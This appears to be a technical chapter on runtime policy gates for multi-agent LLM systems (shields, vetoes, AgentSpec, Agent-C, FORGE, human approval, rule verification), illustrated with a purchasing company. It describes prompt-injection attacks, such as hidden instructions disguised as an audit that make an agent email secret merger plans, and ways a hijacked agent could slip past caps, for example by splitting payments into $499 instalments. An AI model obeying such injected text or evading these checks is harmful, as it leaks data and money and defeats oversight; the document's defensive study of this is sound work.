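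In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built a central shield that receives all agents' actions together. Before training, their software uses a simplified model of the environment to find every state from which the shield can keep the agents safe indefinitely. During training, the shield allows any joint action that leads to one of these states. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible.

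Requiring a system to remain safe indefinitely is stricter than checking only its next state. Suppose a buyer wants to pay a $3,000 deposit on an order, with another $6,000 due on delivery. The deposit would leave $7,000 in the ledger, which the floor allows, but the second payment would leave $1,000, which is below the floor. A shield whose model included the second payment would refuse the deposit. Some shields check only a few steps ahead to save computation, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that they can't guarantee lasting safety.

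ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shields on four grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. They trained the agents for 1,000 episodes, evaluated them over ten more, and repeated this process ten times. They also tested factored shields, each of which covers a block of 3 × 3 cells. An agent can cross into another block only if the shields on both sides approve, and otherwise stays where it is. The table gives averages.

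| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. The central shield also improved rewards on three maps, but the researchers couldn't compute one for more than two agents on those maps because the work grows exponentially with the number of agents. Factored shields handled four agents in another environment. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without shields collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in the other. In the second layout, the shielded agents earned lower rewards than the unshielded ones. These environments were small and fully observed, and the guarantee holds only if the model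 used to build the shield is correct.

Separate shields can also be too strict. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that can each choose 0 or 1, where only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If each shield must allow for anything the other agent might do, both have to forbid 1, which also rules out the safe combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0). The same happens if two buyers each want to spend $5,000 and the ledger has $8,000 available. The company can afford either payment but not both, so two gates that don't communicate would have to refuse both buyers.

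Their solution is a contract in which each agent has an obligation that the others can rely on. For example, if one agent must always choose 0, the other may choose 1. Software checks all the obligations together before training and gives each agent its own list of permitted actions. Three of the six test environments had safety rules that ordinary factored shields couldn't enforce through separate permissions. Where those shields did work, agents earned higher rewards with contracts. But finding contracts takes effort, since the search considered up to 12,001 candidates in the largest environments and certified at most 390.

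Replacing an action is riskier in a purchasing system than on a grid. An agent that stays in its cell loses a turn, but a shield that cuts a $1,600 payment to $1,280 leaves an invoice partly unpaid. Ray also shows that a gate can't enforce any more rules by substituting actions than by blocking them, although substitution may preserve more useful work. For payments, the company should usually refuse the action and let the buyer propose another.

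### How behaviour can change near a limit

Agents that know about a limit may act differently as they approach it. Under the barrier condition, each payment reduces what the next buyer can spend, so a buyer has a reason to pay early. Financial markets offer some evidence, because large numbers of automated traders have long operated under limits set by exchanges.

US exchanges block trades in a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the price, so it slows a fall without limiting how far the price can drop in total, much like a maximum change per step. A separate rule measures falls in the S&P 500 share index from a fixed reference, the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes,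 and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Critics argue that such limits create a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it closer. In January 2016, China began halting trading when the market fell by 5%, and again at 7%. On 7 January, the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme the next day. The episode can't confirm the magnet effect, because prices might have fallen just as fast without the halts.

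Results for individual shares are mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction. One plausible explanation is that traders have less reason to rush if they expect to trade again within minutes.

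Buyers that work for one company don't compete the way traders do, so the effect may be weaker or absent. The company can check by comparing the size and timing of payment requests at different balances. If requests come faster when the balance is near the floor, reserving money for essential orders would give buyers less reason to hurry.

### Testing an action against a physical model

The effect of a payment on the ledger is easy to calculate, but a change to a building's cooling system may take hours to show its full effect. Ghoroghi proposes running each such action through a physical model before it reaches the equipment. In his example of an office building on a summer afternoon, occupied rooms must never exceed 28°C. The normal upper limit is 26°C, which can rise to 27°C if the tenants' agent consents.

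At 13:20, an agent for the electricity grid asks the building to reduce its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00, and to answer within a minute. The building's agent offers a cut of 150 kilowatts by letting the cooling water warm by three degrees. The model predicts a room temperature of 27.5°C, plus or minus 1°C. The checker uses the top of that range, 28.5°C, and rejects the plan.

The building's agent then proposes to cool the rooms in advance, warm the water by only two degrees and save 120 kilowatts. The model now predicts 26.9°C, or 27.9°C with the margin added, so the checker accepts the proposal. The whole exchange takes 47 seconds.

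The checker generally blocks an action only when the harm would be immediate and the model can predict it well in the time available. It doesn't block actions over their carbon emissions, because one event has little effect on the building's carbon account and forecasts of the grid's emissions are less certain than the thermal model. The proposal instead compares the account with meter readings afterwards.

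With a margin of 1.2°C instead of 1°C, the revised plan would reach 28.1°C, and the checker would refuse it too. Ghoroghi describes the 1°C figure as illustrative and says real margins for such models are often larger. He presents the design as a research agenda and has not tested it in a building.

### Staging, approval and rollback

Some changes can wait for review before they affect other agents. Suppose a buyer wants to update a supplier's bank details with `write_record`. The gate can save the new details as a draft, which other buyers can't use, and show a person the old and new versions. If the person approves, the gate should check that nobody has changed the record since the review, then publish exactly that draft. If someone has changed the record, the approval might no longer make sense.

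Staging works well for files and records, but a team can't make a private copy of a running server cluster or a bank. Combining drafts can also cause problems. Lyu and colleagues note that software for merging code catches edits to the same lines, but that the merged program may still fail to run.

If a change has to take effect immediately, the system can prepare to undo it. In CoAgent, each tool that makes a reversible change has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo will need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. For example, a tool must save a copy of a database before deleting it, because it can't reconstruct the contents afterwards.

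Undoing one agent's change can damage another's. Suppose an order is for 50 units. Buyer A adds 100 and buyer B then adds 20, for a total of 170. Restoring the record from before A's change would give 50 and erase B's addition. The correct result is 70. CoAgent handles such cases by undoing the later changes in reverse order and reapplying the ones that should remain. Other agents may have acted on the value before the undo, so the system has to tell them about the undo.

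An undo must stay within the same limits as any other change. If the ledger stands at $2,500 and somebody reverses a $1,000 refund that the company recorded by mistake, the balance falls to $1,500. The company had less money than it thought, and the buyers may already have spent the $1,000. Once the mistaken refund has entered the ledger, no gate can prevent this shortfall, but a gate can stop further payments until staff add money.

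Emails and payments cannot be reliably undone. CoAgent holds such actions until every agent earlier in its sequence has finished, so that no later correction can invalidate them. The purchasing system could let buyers revise an order freely and release the payment only when the order is final. Once a payment or email has been sent, the company can ask the supplier for a refund or email a correction, but the supplier may refuse, and the recipient may have already read the first email.

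## Vetoing single actions

A $500 payment to a fraudster can fit within every spending cap and leave the ledger balance well above its minimum. To stop it, the company needs a veto on the payment itself.

### The parts of a veto

A veto consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger is the event that makes the gate check the rule, such as a proposed `transfer`. The condition is a test, such as whether the account is missing from the list of approved suppliers. The response is what the gate does when the condition holds.

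The gate can block the action, replace it, refer it to a person or end the agent's run. Ending the run makes sense if someone seems to have hijacked the agent, but it is a harsh response to a mistyped account number.

A refusal should name the blocked action and a permitted next step, because an agent that receives only an error may retry the same call. The message shouldn't reveal more than the agent needs. For example, a hijacked buying agent that learns payments of $500 or more require approval can avoid it by paying in instalments of $499.

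Blocking an action isn't always the safest response. A buyer that does nothing usually causes little harm, but a self-driving car that stops in the fast lane is dangerous. So when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, a rule by Wang and colleagues changes the car's settings, including the distances it must keep when following, yielding and overtaking.

### Defaults and conflicting rules

A gate needs a default for actions that no rule covers. Under default-allow, a new tool like `run_code` works without restriction until somebody writes a rule for it. Under default-deny, which Microsoft's toolkit offers as its strict mode, the new tool doesn't work until somebody permits it, so a forgotten rule leads to complaints about a blocked tool rather than losses. As with outages, the company can choose a default for each tool. For example, it can deny `transfer`, `send_email` and `start_agent`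 by default and allow reading public price lists.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the finance team permits all transfers under $1,000, and the security team forbids transfers to unapproved accounts. A $500 transfer to an unapproved account matches both rules. If permissions took priority, the finance team would have unknowingly overridden the security rule for transfers under $1,000. If the most recent rule took priority, the result would depend on which team edited the file last.

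*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that blocks an action if any rule denies it. FORGE allows the action if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. If no rule applies, it uses the default. Adding a permission therefore never unlocks an action that another rule denies. The drawback is that an exception has to be written into the denial itself. For example, a finance team can't create an exception to the security team's rule without editing that rule.

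### A payment veto in full

The purchasing company could write its rule on payees like this:

```
before transfer(account, amount, order)
    account is missing                        -> block
    account is not on the approved list       -> block
    account details changed in last 7 days,
      and no approval for this account,
      amount and order                        -> ask a person
    otherwise                                 -> no objection
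```

The gate checks the lines in order and stops at the first match. "No objection" doesn't release the payment, because the $2,000 floor and the spending caps still apply.

The first line is included because a rule that compares the account with a list can be written so that it applies only when an account is given. Palumbo and colleagues needed a separate rule for missing destinations for this reason. The third line addresses a common fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier and sends new bank details.

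The buyers must not be able to edit the approved list. If a buyer can use `write_record` to add an account to the list and then pay it, the veto is useless. If the list is unavailable, the gate should treat the account as unapproved.

### AgentSpec and its three tests

AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, follows the same structure. A rule can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, carrying out a predefined action, or having the language model reconsider its plan. If a rule has several conditions, all of them must hold. AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule.

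The conditions are ordinary functions, usually in Python, and a rule is only as good as its functions. One rule for coding agents, for example, looks for programs that fetch a page from an unapproved website and output its content. The function searches the program's text for both steps but doesn't check whether the content being output came from the fetched page.

The researchers tested hand-written rules in three domains. For coding agents, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). The paper's figure of over 90% appears to leave out two categories with 58 programs, in which the agent hadn't written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Of the other 31 unflagged programs, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing.

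The second test used a household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, on pouring, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. It permits pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, making it a small default-deny policy.

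For self-driving cars, six rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. In the coding and robot tests, checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run.

The researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that the language can express many useful vetoes, but they are weaker evidence of how well such rules handle dangers that nobody has described in advance.

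The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the coding agent and the robot, they gave the model a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

| Domain | Result | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Stopped 87.3% of risky programs | Protected only the files named in the examples |
| Household robot | Precision 95.6%, recall 71.0% | Banned all pouring; allowed a kettle of wine on the stove |
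| Self-driving car | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios | Limited speed in bad weather only in the fast lane |

Precision is the share of blocked cases that are really dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules block. But the paper also describes the 95.6% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall. The faults in the rules are more informative than these two figures. The model wrote some rules too narrowly and others too broadly, and a test containing only dangerous cases would not have revealed the ban on watering plants.

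### Vetoes on the order of actions

"No payment without an earlier approval" requires the gate to check the history as well as the call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system for rules of this kind. Its `Before` rule has four parts: the call to restrict, the condition under which the restriction applies, the call that must have come earlier, and a condition that links the two. In slightly simplified notation, the purchasing company could write:

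Before(transfer(*order*, *amount*), *amount* > 500, approve(*order′*, *amount′*), *order′* = *order* and *amount′* = *amount*)

Without the link, one approval would allow every later payment. The conditions can also refer to the result of the earlier call and to the current state of a tool. In one of the paper's examples, a shop's agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

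Combining such rules can forbid more than their author meant. Suppose the company wants a quote, then an approval, then a payment. If it requires a quote before every approval and an approval before every payment, it also forbids approving a new supplier without a quote, even though that approval has nothing to do with a payment.

To check a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make formulas true, then looks for a continuation of the run that would satisfy all the rules. If it finds one, the call goes ahead. If none exists, the trace is a bad prefix, as described earlier, so Agent-C discards the call and the model has to produce another. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver can't reach an answer, so a difficult formula can cause a false block but not a miss.

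Agent-C works while the model is still writing the call. If Agent-C can access the model's next-token probabilities, it can go back to the last acceptable part of the call and continue from there. Commercial providers generally don't reveal all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies and Agent-C releases a call, the new trace also complies. A trace "complies" here if some continuation could satisfy the rules, even if the agent never produces it. For example, under an `After` rule that requires a confirmation after every payment, Agent-C allows the payment because the confirmation could still come. If the agent then tries to finish without confirming, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the money has already gone. The proof for complete runs covers only those that end without such an error,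 so it is consistent with the earlier result that no gate can guarantee a confirmation.

The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the state of the tools. This is false for the ledger, because six buyers and a bank that deducts fees can all change it. The company could use Agent-C to enforce the order of approvals and payments, but a condition on the balance would still need a lock or a reservation.

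The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Its agents followed the policies in every run, as expected, since the test measures compliance with the rules that Agent-C enforces. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5, apparently because blocking a wrong step helped the agents find the right one.

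### Bans on combinations

Some actions are acceptable separately but not together, regardless of which comes first. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* includes bans on such combinations. In the purchasing system, for example, the same agent should not both approve an order and pay for it. The gate can record when an agent has taken one of these actions on an order, and block that agent from taking the other.

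A ban of this kind is a safety property, because the action that completes the combination also completes a bad prefix. The gate can therefore guarantee the ban if it observes every action in the combination and records each one under the right agent and order. Delegation makes this harder. If a buyer approves an order and then starts a helper to pay for it, separate records for the two agents show no violation, so the gate has to count the helper's actions as the buyer's.

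Combination bans are too broad for protecting confidential data. If a rule bans an agent from both reading a confidential quote and sending outside email, an agent that has already sent an email can't read the quote, even though that email couldn't have leaked it. If the agent reads the quote first, a later email may still have nothing to do with it. A more precise veto needs provenance, the record of which earlier messages, data and actions may have influenced an action.

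### How FORGE traces influence across agents

FORGE stores provenance in an event graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow leads from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The arrows follow a version of the happens-before relation, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978 for systems of several computers. Event *x* happens before event *y* in any of these cases:

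- The same agent produced *x* and then *y*.
- *x* is a message that an agent received before it produced *y*.
- *x* is a tool call and *y* is its result, or *x* is a result that an agent received before it produced *y*.
- A chain of such steps leads from *x* to *y*.

If no chain connects two events, FORGE treats them as concurrent, whatever the clock says.

Suppose a rival supplier emails the purchasing company and asks what other suppliers are charging. The table shows how that request could be combined with a confidential quote. FORGE uses "tainted" to describe data from an untrusted source and anything that data may have influenced.

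| Event | What happens | Depends directly on | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer A's tool returns a confidential quote | – | Secret |
| 2 | Buyer A sends the planner a summary | 1 | Secret |
| 3 | The mail agent's tool returns the rival's email | – | Tainted |
| 4 | The mail agent passes the request to the planner | 3 | Tainted |
| 5 | The planner sends the mail agent a brief | 2, 4 | Secret, tainted |
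| 6 | The mail agent proposes a reply to the rival | 3, 4, 5 | Secret, tainted |
| 7 | Buyer B proposes an email about delivery dates | – | None |

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language that researchers developed for querying databases. With names adapted to the purchasing system, the rules that block event 6 are:

1. Tainted(*e*) ← Untrusted(*e*)
2. Tainted(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *d*) and Tainted(*d*)
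3. Secret(*e*) ← Confidential(*e*)
4. Secret(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *d*) and Secret(*d*)
5. Deny(*a*) ← OutsideEmail(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and Secret(*a*)

The arrow means "if", so rule 2 makes an event tainted if it depends on a tainted event. The gate starts with the facts that event 1 is confidential and event 3 is untrusted. Rule 3 labels event 1 as secret. Rule 4 then passes the label from event 1 to event 2, from event 2 to event 5, and from event 5 to event 6. Rules 1 and 2 do the same for taint, from event 3 through events 4 and 5 to event 6. Event 6 is an outside email with both labels, so rule 5 denies it.

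No rule denies event 7, even if buyer B proposed this email a second after buyer A read the quote. A gate that treated every earlier event in a single log as an influence would have labelled the email secret too.

Rule 5 targets attacks in which outside text causes agents to send out secrets. It would not stop the planner from leaking the quote on its own initiative. To cover that case as well, the company can remove the taint condition, which gives a version of its ban on outside email after reading confidential prices:

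Deny(*a*) ← OutsideEmail(*a*) and Secret(*a*)

Rules 2 and 4 refer to themselves, so they can follow chains of any length, and whoever writes them doesn't need to know how many agents will pass a message on. Evaluating Datalog rules over a finite set of facts always terminates, so the gate always gets an answer.

### How FORGE decides

When an agent proposes an action, FORGE takes these steps:

1. It finds the message that led to the action.
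2. It waits until the rule engine's copy of the graph contains everything that happened before that message.
3. It collects facts about the action, the verified identity of whoever is responsible for it, and the relevant part of the graph.
4. It derives everything that follows from these facts under the rules.
5. It blocks the action if the result includes a denial, and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise it releases the action if a rule allows it, or applies the default.

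The wait in step 2 prevents a race in which the gate approves event 6 before the arrows from events 2 and 4 arrive.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no denied action takes effect if the system has complete mediation and faithful observation. Faithful observation includes the arrows in the graph. If a function starts several tasks at once and they exchange messages before FORGE has recorded them, the graph can be incomplete when the gate makes its decision.

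Under taint and secrecy rules, extra arrows spread labels and so lead to more blocking, which is why the paper describes them as conservative. But they can lead to less blocking under a rule that requires an approval somewhere in an action's history. An extra arrow can link a payment to an approval meant for something else, and the gate will then allow a payment it should have blocked.

### What FORGE stopped in tests

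In the simplest test, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing hidden instructions, disguised as a compliance audit, to send secret merger plans to an outside address. When the only defence was a warning in the prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE prevented this in all five trials under each of three rule configurations, and the agent always completed a harmless email task. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. These trials show that the rules worked as written against one attack, but not how well they cover others.

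A multi-agent test used MALADE, a system that studies whether drugs cause particular health outcomes. Five specialised agents answered three questions, such as whether benzodiazepines cause acute liver injury. One agent retrieved drug labels from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. The policy required it to obtain approval in every new session and to act for a user with the right role.

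In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests to the database. When FORGE was used, it blocked all 40 unauthorised attempts, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE raised the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because of the blocked calls and retries. An approval from an earlier session didn't count, even if the same kind of agent had obtained it.

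The tests of business rules used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with three models and 164 airline and retail tasks. All agents had the written policy in their prompts, and some also had FORGE. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on both. Most trials in which FORGE blocked an action still succeeded (52 of 68 airline trials and 108 of 131 retail trials).

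With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, including communication with the gate. So when FORGE slows a system down, it is probably because of the extra work agents do after a refusal.

### The loss of useful work on AgentDojo

The results were less favourable on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain instructions from an attacker. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to carry out banking, travel and office tasks. Each configuration ran five times on 97 normal tasks and 949 attacks. In every configuration below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps the model stay on task.

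| Additional defence | Normal tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Only tools that a model selects from the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, rules on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, rules on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

Both sets of FORGE rules stopped nearly all attacks, but even under the better set, agents completed about a quarter fewer normal tasks than without the rules. Many agents didn't recover from a refusal. Under the rules on each argument, they completed only 36 of the 151 normal runs in which FORGE blocked something. Restricting the agent to selected tools preserved more useful work but let through over three times as many attacks.

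The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without these attacks, the success rate for both sets of rules falls to 0.3% or less. In all the remaining successful attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE didn't check final answers in this test, so its rules could not have prevented that.

### Why taint spreads to almost everything

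A language model receives its whole context each time it produces a message, and software outside the model can't determine which parts affected that message. FORGE therefore records every message in the context as an influence. Once an agent has read one untrusted document, everything it does afterwards is tainted.

In the purchasing system, this would happen within minutes. Once the mail agent reads a supplier's email, all its later actions are tainted. Its report to the planner taints all the planner's later instructions, which then taint the six buyers. If one buyer has also passed a confidential quote to the planner, the secret label spreads the same way. Rule 5 would then block almost every outside email, including a harmless question about delivery dates.

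The third configuration in the table uses rules from an earlier system, FIDES, that forbid consequential actions once untrusted content is in the context. With these rules, agents completed only a third of their normal tasks.

The rules on each argument are less strict because they depend on where the important values in a call came from. A tainted buyer could pay an account from the company's approved list, but not one that appears only in a supplier's email. The user must also have asked for that type of action. FORGE checks this against the user's original request alone, so text in a supplier's email can't count as consent.

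Some requests don't name their target, as when a user asks an agent to delete the largest file. The gate then has to identify the file from the file list. After the deletion, another file is the largest, so an agent that read the list again could delete that one too. To prevent this, Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that blocks the deletion if any file list in the context has a different largest file. The rules didn't enforce some other criteria, such as a user's price limit, so in three runs without the repeated request, an attacker got an agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris.

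Checking an email's recipients doesn't protect its content. The rival supplier may well be on the company's list of permitted recipients, and a reply to it could still contain the confidential quote. To guard against this, the company still needs the secret label, so it has to slow the label's spread. It can start a new agent for each job and give it only the context the job requires. It can also remove the label at defined points, for example when a message contains only an order number that the gate has checked against the company's records. Each such point is an exception to the rule, and a mistake there can leak a price without further warning.

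### Which actions to send to a person

Human approval is useful when a rule can identify a risky action but can't determine whether it is right. For example, if a supplier's account changed last week, a reviewer can phone the supplier before a payment goes out, which the gate can't do. The loss could be large and hard to reverse, and such changes are rare enough for someone to check each one. A payment to an account outside the approved list doesn't need a reviewer, since the rule is enough to decide it.

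In the AgentSpec tests, the researchers inspected the 333 programs that their rules had flagged. They judged all 58 flagged programs in four risk categories harmless and allowed them, but allowed none in the other categories. Better rules could therefore have produced the same decisions without reviewers. A company that logs its approvals can look for similar patterns and turn them into rules.

These reviewers were researchers who examined each case carefully. Neither they nor Palumbo and colleagues measured how well people decide when requests pile up, but the workload can be estimated from the FORGE tests, in which FORGE blocked 93 calls in 600 airline conversations. At that rate, an airline that had 10,000 such conversations a day and sent the blocked calls to people would have 1,550 to review daily, which would take about 52 hours at two minutes each. Without enough staff for this, either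 customers would wait or reviewers would spend less time on each request, which is the situation Kaptein and colleagues warn about.

Agents can add to the load by repeating requests. In the drug-safety test, FORGE's message included an instruction for the agent to repeat its request until it got approval. This did no harm with an automated approval tool, but a person who gets the same request ten times may eventually give in. The gate should record refusals and limit how many requests each agent can make.

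An approval must also apply to one specific action. In the airline test, FORGE accepted a customer's confirmation from any earlier point in the conversation and didn't tie it to a particular reservation, so agreement to one change could allow another. The retail rules accepted an earlier confirmation only for the same order and matching details. The purchasing company should tie each approval to an account, an amount and an order, and let the buyer use it only once. After approval, the gate has to check the other rules again, because the balance may have fallen while the reviewer was deciding.

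If nobody answers, the gate should treat the request as refused. Palumbo and colleagues applied this rule in a test with OpenClaw, a personal assistant, where details of an unreleased product could reach a client only after a vice-president approved. When nobody answered, the details stayed inside the company. Under the same rule, an overloaded reviewer at the purchasing company would delay payments but wouldn't let any through unchecked.

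## Checking a rule set before deployment and in operation

The purchasing company now has caps, a $2,000 floor and a list of vetoes. Each rule may work as written, but the company still has to check whether the rules cover its purchasing policy and whether agents can finish an order with all of them in force.

### From policy text to rules

A purchasing policy usually starts as a document for people. Whoever turns it into rules should check that each requirement has either a rule or a note explaining why no gate can enforce it and what the company does instead. They should also trace each rule back to the document, since a rule with no source there may block work that nobody meant to forbid.

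Citing the source text for a rule doesn't show that the two mean the same thing. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns customer service policies for retail, airline and telecom agents into 45 rules over 43 tools. The rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Software drafted them and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two of them are stricter than the text, so the evaluation keeps a separate count of the calls that those two stop.

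Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, automated most of this work at IBM. A language model first assigns each passage of a policy to the tools it governs and quotes the passage as evidence. It also writes examples of compliant and forbidden requests. These examples then become tests, and a model rewrites the guard code for each tool until the code passes them or the attempts run out.

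The best mapping, by GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the relevant passages. Misses matter more than wrong matches, because a reviewer can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. IBM's review screen therefore shows which parts of the document no rule covers. The software also sets aside requirements that a guard doesn't have the information to check, with an explanation for the reviewer.

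The researchers then wrote 61 tests by hand. Guards based on a manual mapping passed 82% of them on average, and fully automatic guards passed 75%. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the automatic guards still raised the share of successful attempts from 45% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all ten attempts from 5 to 11. But because automatic guards failed a quarter of the handwritten tests, the company shouldn't let one protect payments without a review.

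The released software may also differ from the published design. In Zwerdling and colleagues' design, a guard receives the conversation as an input so that it can check for a customer's consent. But *PolicyGuard* (2026), which compares its own approach with this system, reports that the generated guards have no access to the conversation and so can't check for consent.

### Faults in machine-written rules

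In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted the faults that appear when a language model extracts rules from a policy. They ran the extraction five times on each of two customer service policies and got 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a shop's. Many candidates were duplicates. The table counts those that named real tools but could not have worked properly.

| Fault | Airline | Shop |
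|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands a customer's confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on a parameter that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The extracted rule blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the agent had done so, and so no conversation could have got past authentication. A larger commercial model made a similar mistake when it wrote an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool. That rule would have blocked every call.

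Simple software found all these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their parameters, and with two small tables describing the conditions that rules may use. After repairs, merging and a majority vote, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. They cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. People still had to write a total of 34 conditions for three policies, and the checks can't establish that a condition matches the policy's meaning.

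A rule's form also determines what happens when information is missing. "Block unless the order has an approval" stops the payment if the approval record is unavailable, whereas "Block if the order is in dispute" lets it through if the dispute record is unavailable. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the "unless" form for confirmations and authorisations.

### Which kinds of rule are easiest to get right

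The table ranks seven kinds of rule, from easiest to hardest, by how exactly an author can state them and how well anyone can verify them.

| Kind of rule | Purchasing example | Expressing it | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Pay only approved suppliers | One lookup | Each call can be tested alone, with no history |
| Count | At most 100 emails an hour | A number, a scope and a time window | Few values to check, but all gateways must share the count |
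| Order of actions | Approval before payment | The two actions must refer to the same order and amount | A short record per order is enough, but several such rules can block one another |
| Separation of duties | The approver may not pay | "Same agent" must include helpers | Depends on a correct record of who started whom |
| Data flow | No outside email after reading confidential prices | Needs labels and points where the gate removes them | The label rules can be checked, but missing influences can't be found from the rules |
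| Joint invariant | At least $2,000 in the ledger | One inequality | Must hold for every route and every combination of simultaneous changes |
| Condition on meaning | No email that pressures a supplier | Easy in words, but with no exact test | Only error rates on samples |

The hardest rules to verify can be the shortest to write. The difficulty ranking of data-flow rules and joint invariants is debatable. For example, a minimum balance is about as easy to enforce as a count if a single database holds the balance and can refuse a write, but much harder if the balance is spread over several systems, such as a ledger, a bank account and a list of unpaid orders.

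Rule writers can use the ranking to replace a rule that is hard to test with an easier one. For example, the company could replace "don't send suppliers misleading messages" with a list of approved templates for routine emails. It would lose some flexibility, but it could test the new rule exactly.

### What software can find in advance

Software can look for three kinds of fault before any agent runs.

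Two rules contradict each other if one requires what the other forbids. For example, one rule might require every order email to include the supplier's account number, while another forbids any email from containing one. To find such contradictions, a solver searches for an action to which both rules apply.

A rule is redundant if another rule already blocks everything it blocks. A ban on transfers over $1,000 adds nothing to a ban on transfers over $500. The solver searches for an action that the $1,000 ban blocks and the $500 ban allows, and finds none. The redundant rule does no harm by itself, but it may mean that somebody typed the wrong number.

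A rule can never fire if no run reaches the situation it describes. For example, if one rule requires approval for transfers over $500 and another team later bans those transfers, the approval request will never appear again. Renaming a tool can also make a rule inactive. A rule that hasn't fired yet may still work, since a good cap can go years without blocking anything.

FORGE includes analyses of this kind for its Datalog rules, but Yu and colleagues note that its developers don't report how often the analyses find faults.

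### When no software can tell whether a rule will ever fire

Rules that depend on history are harder to analyse because the analysis software has to consider all possible runs. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero, no program can always determine whether a rule set in that language will ever block anything.

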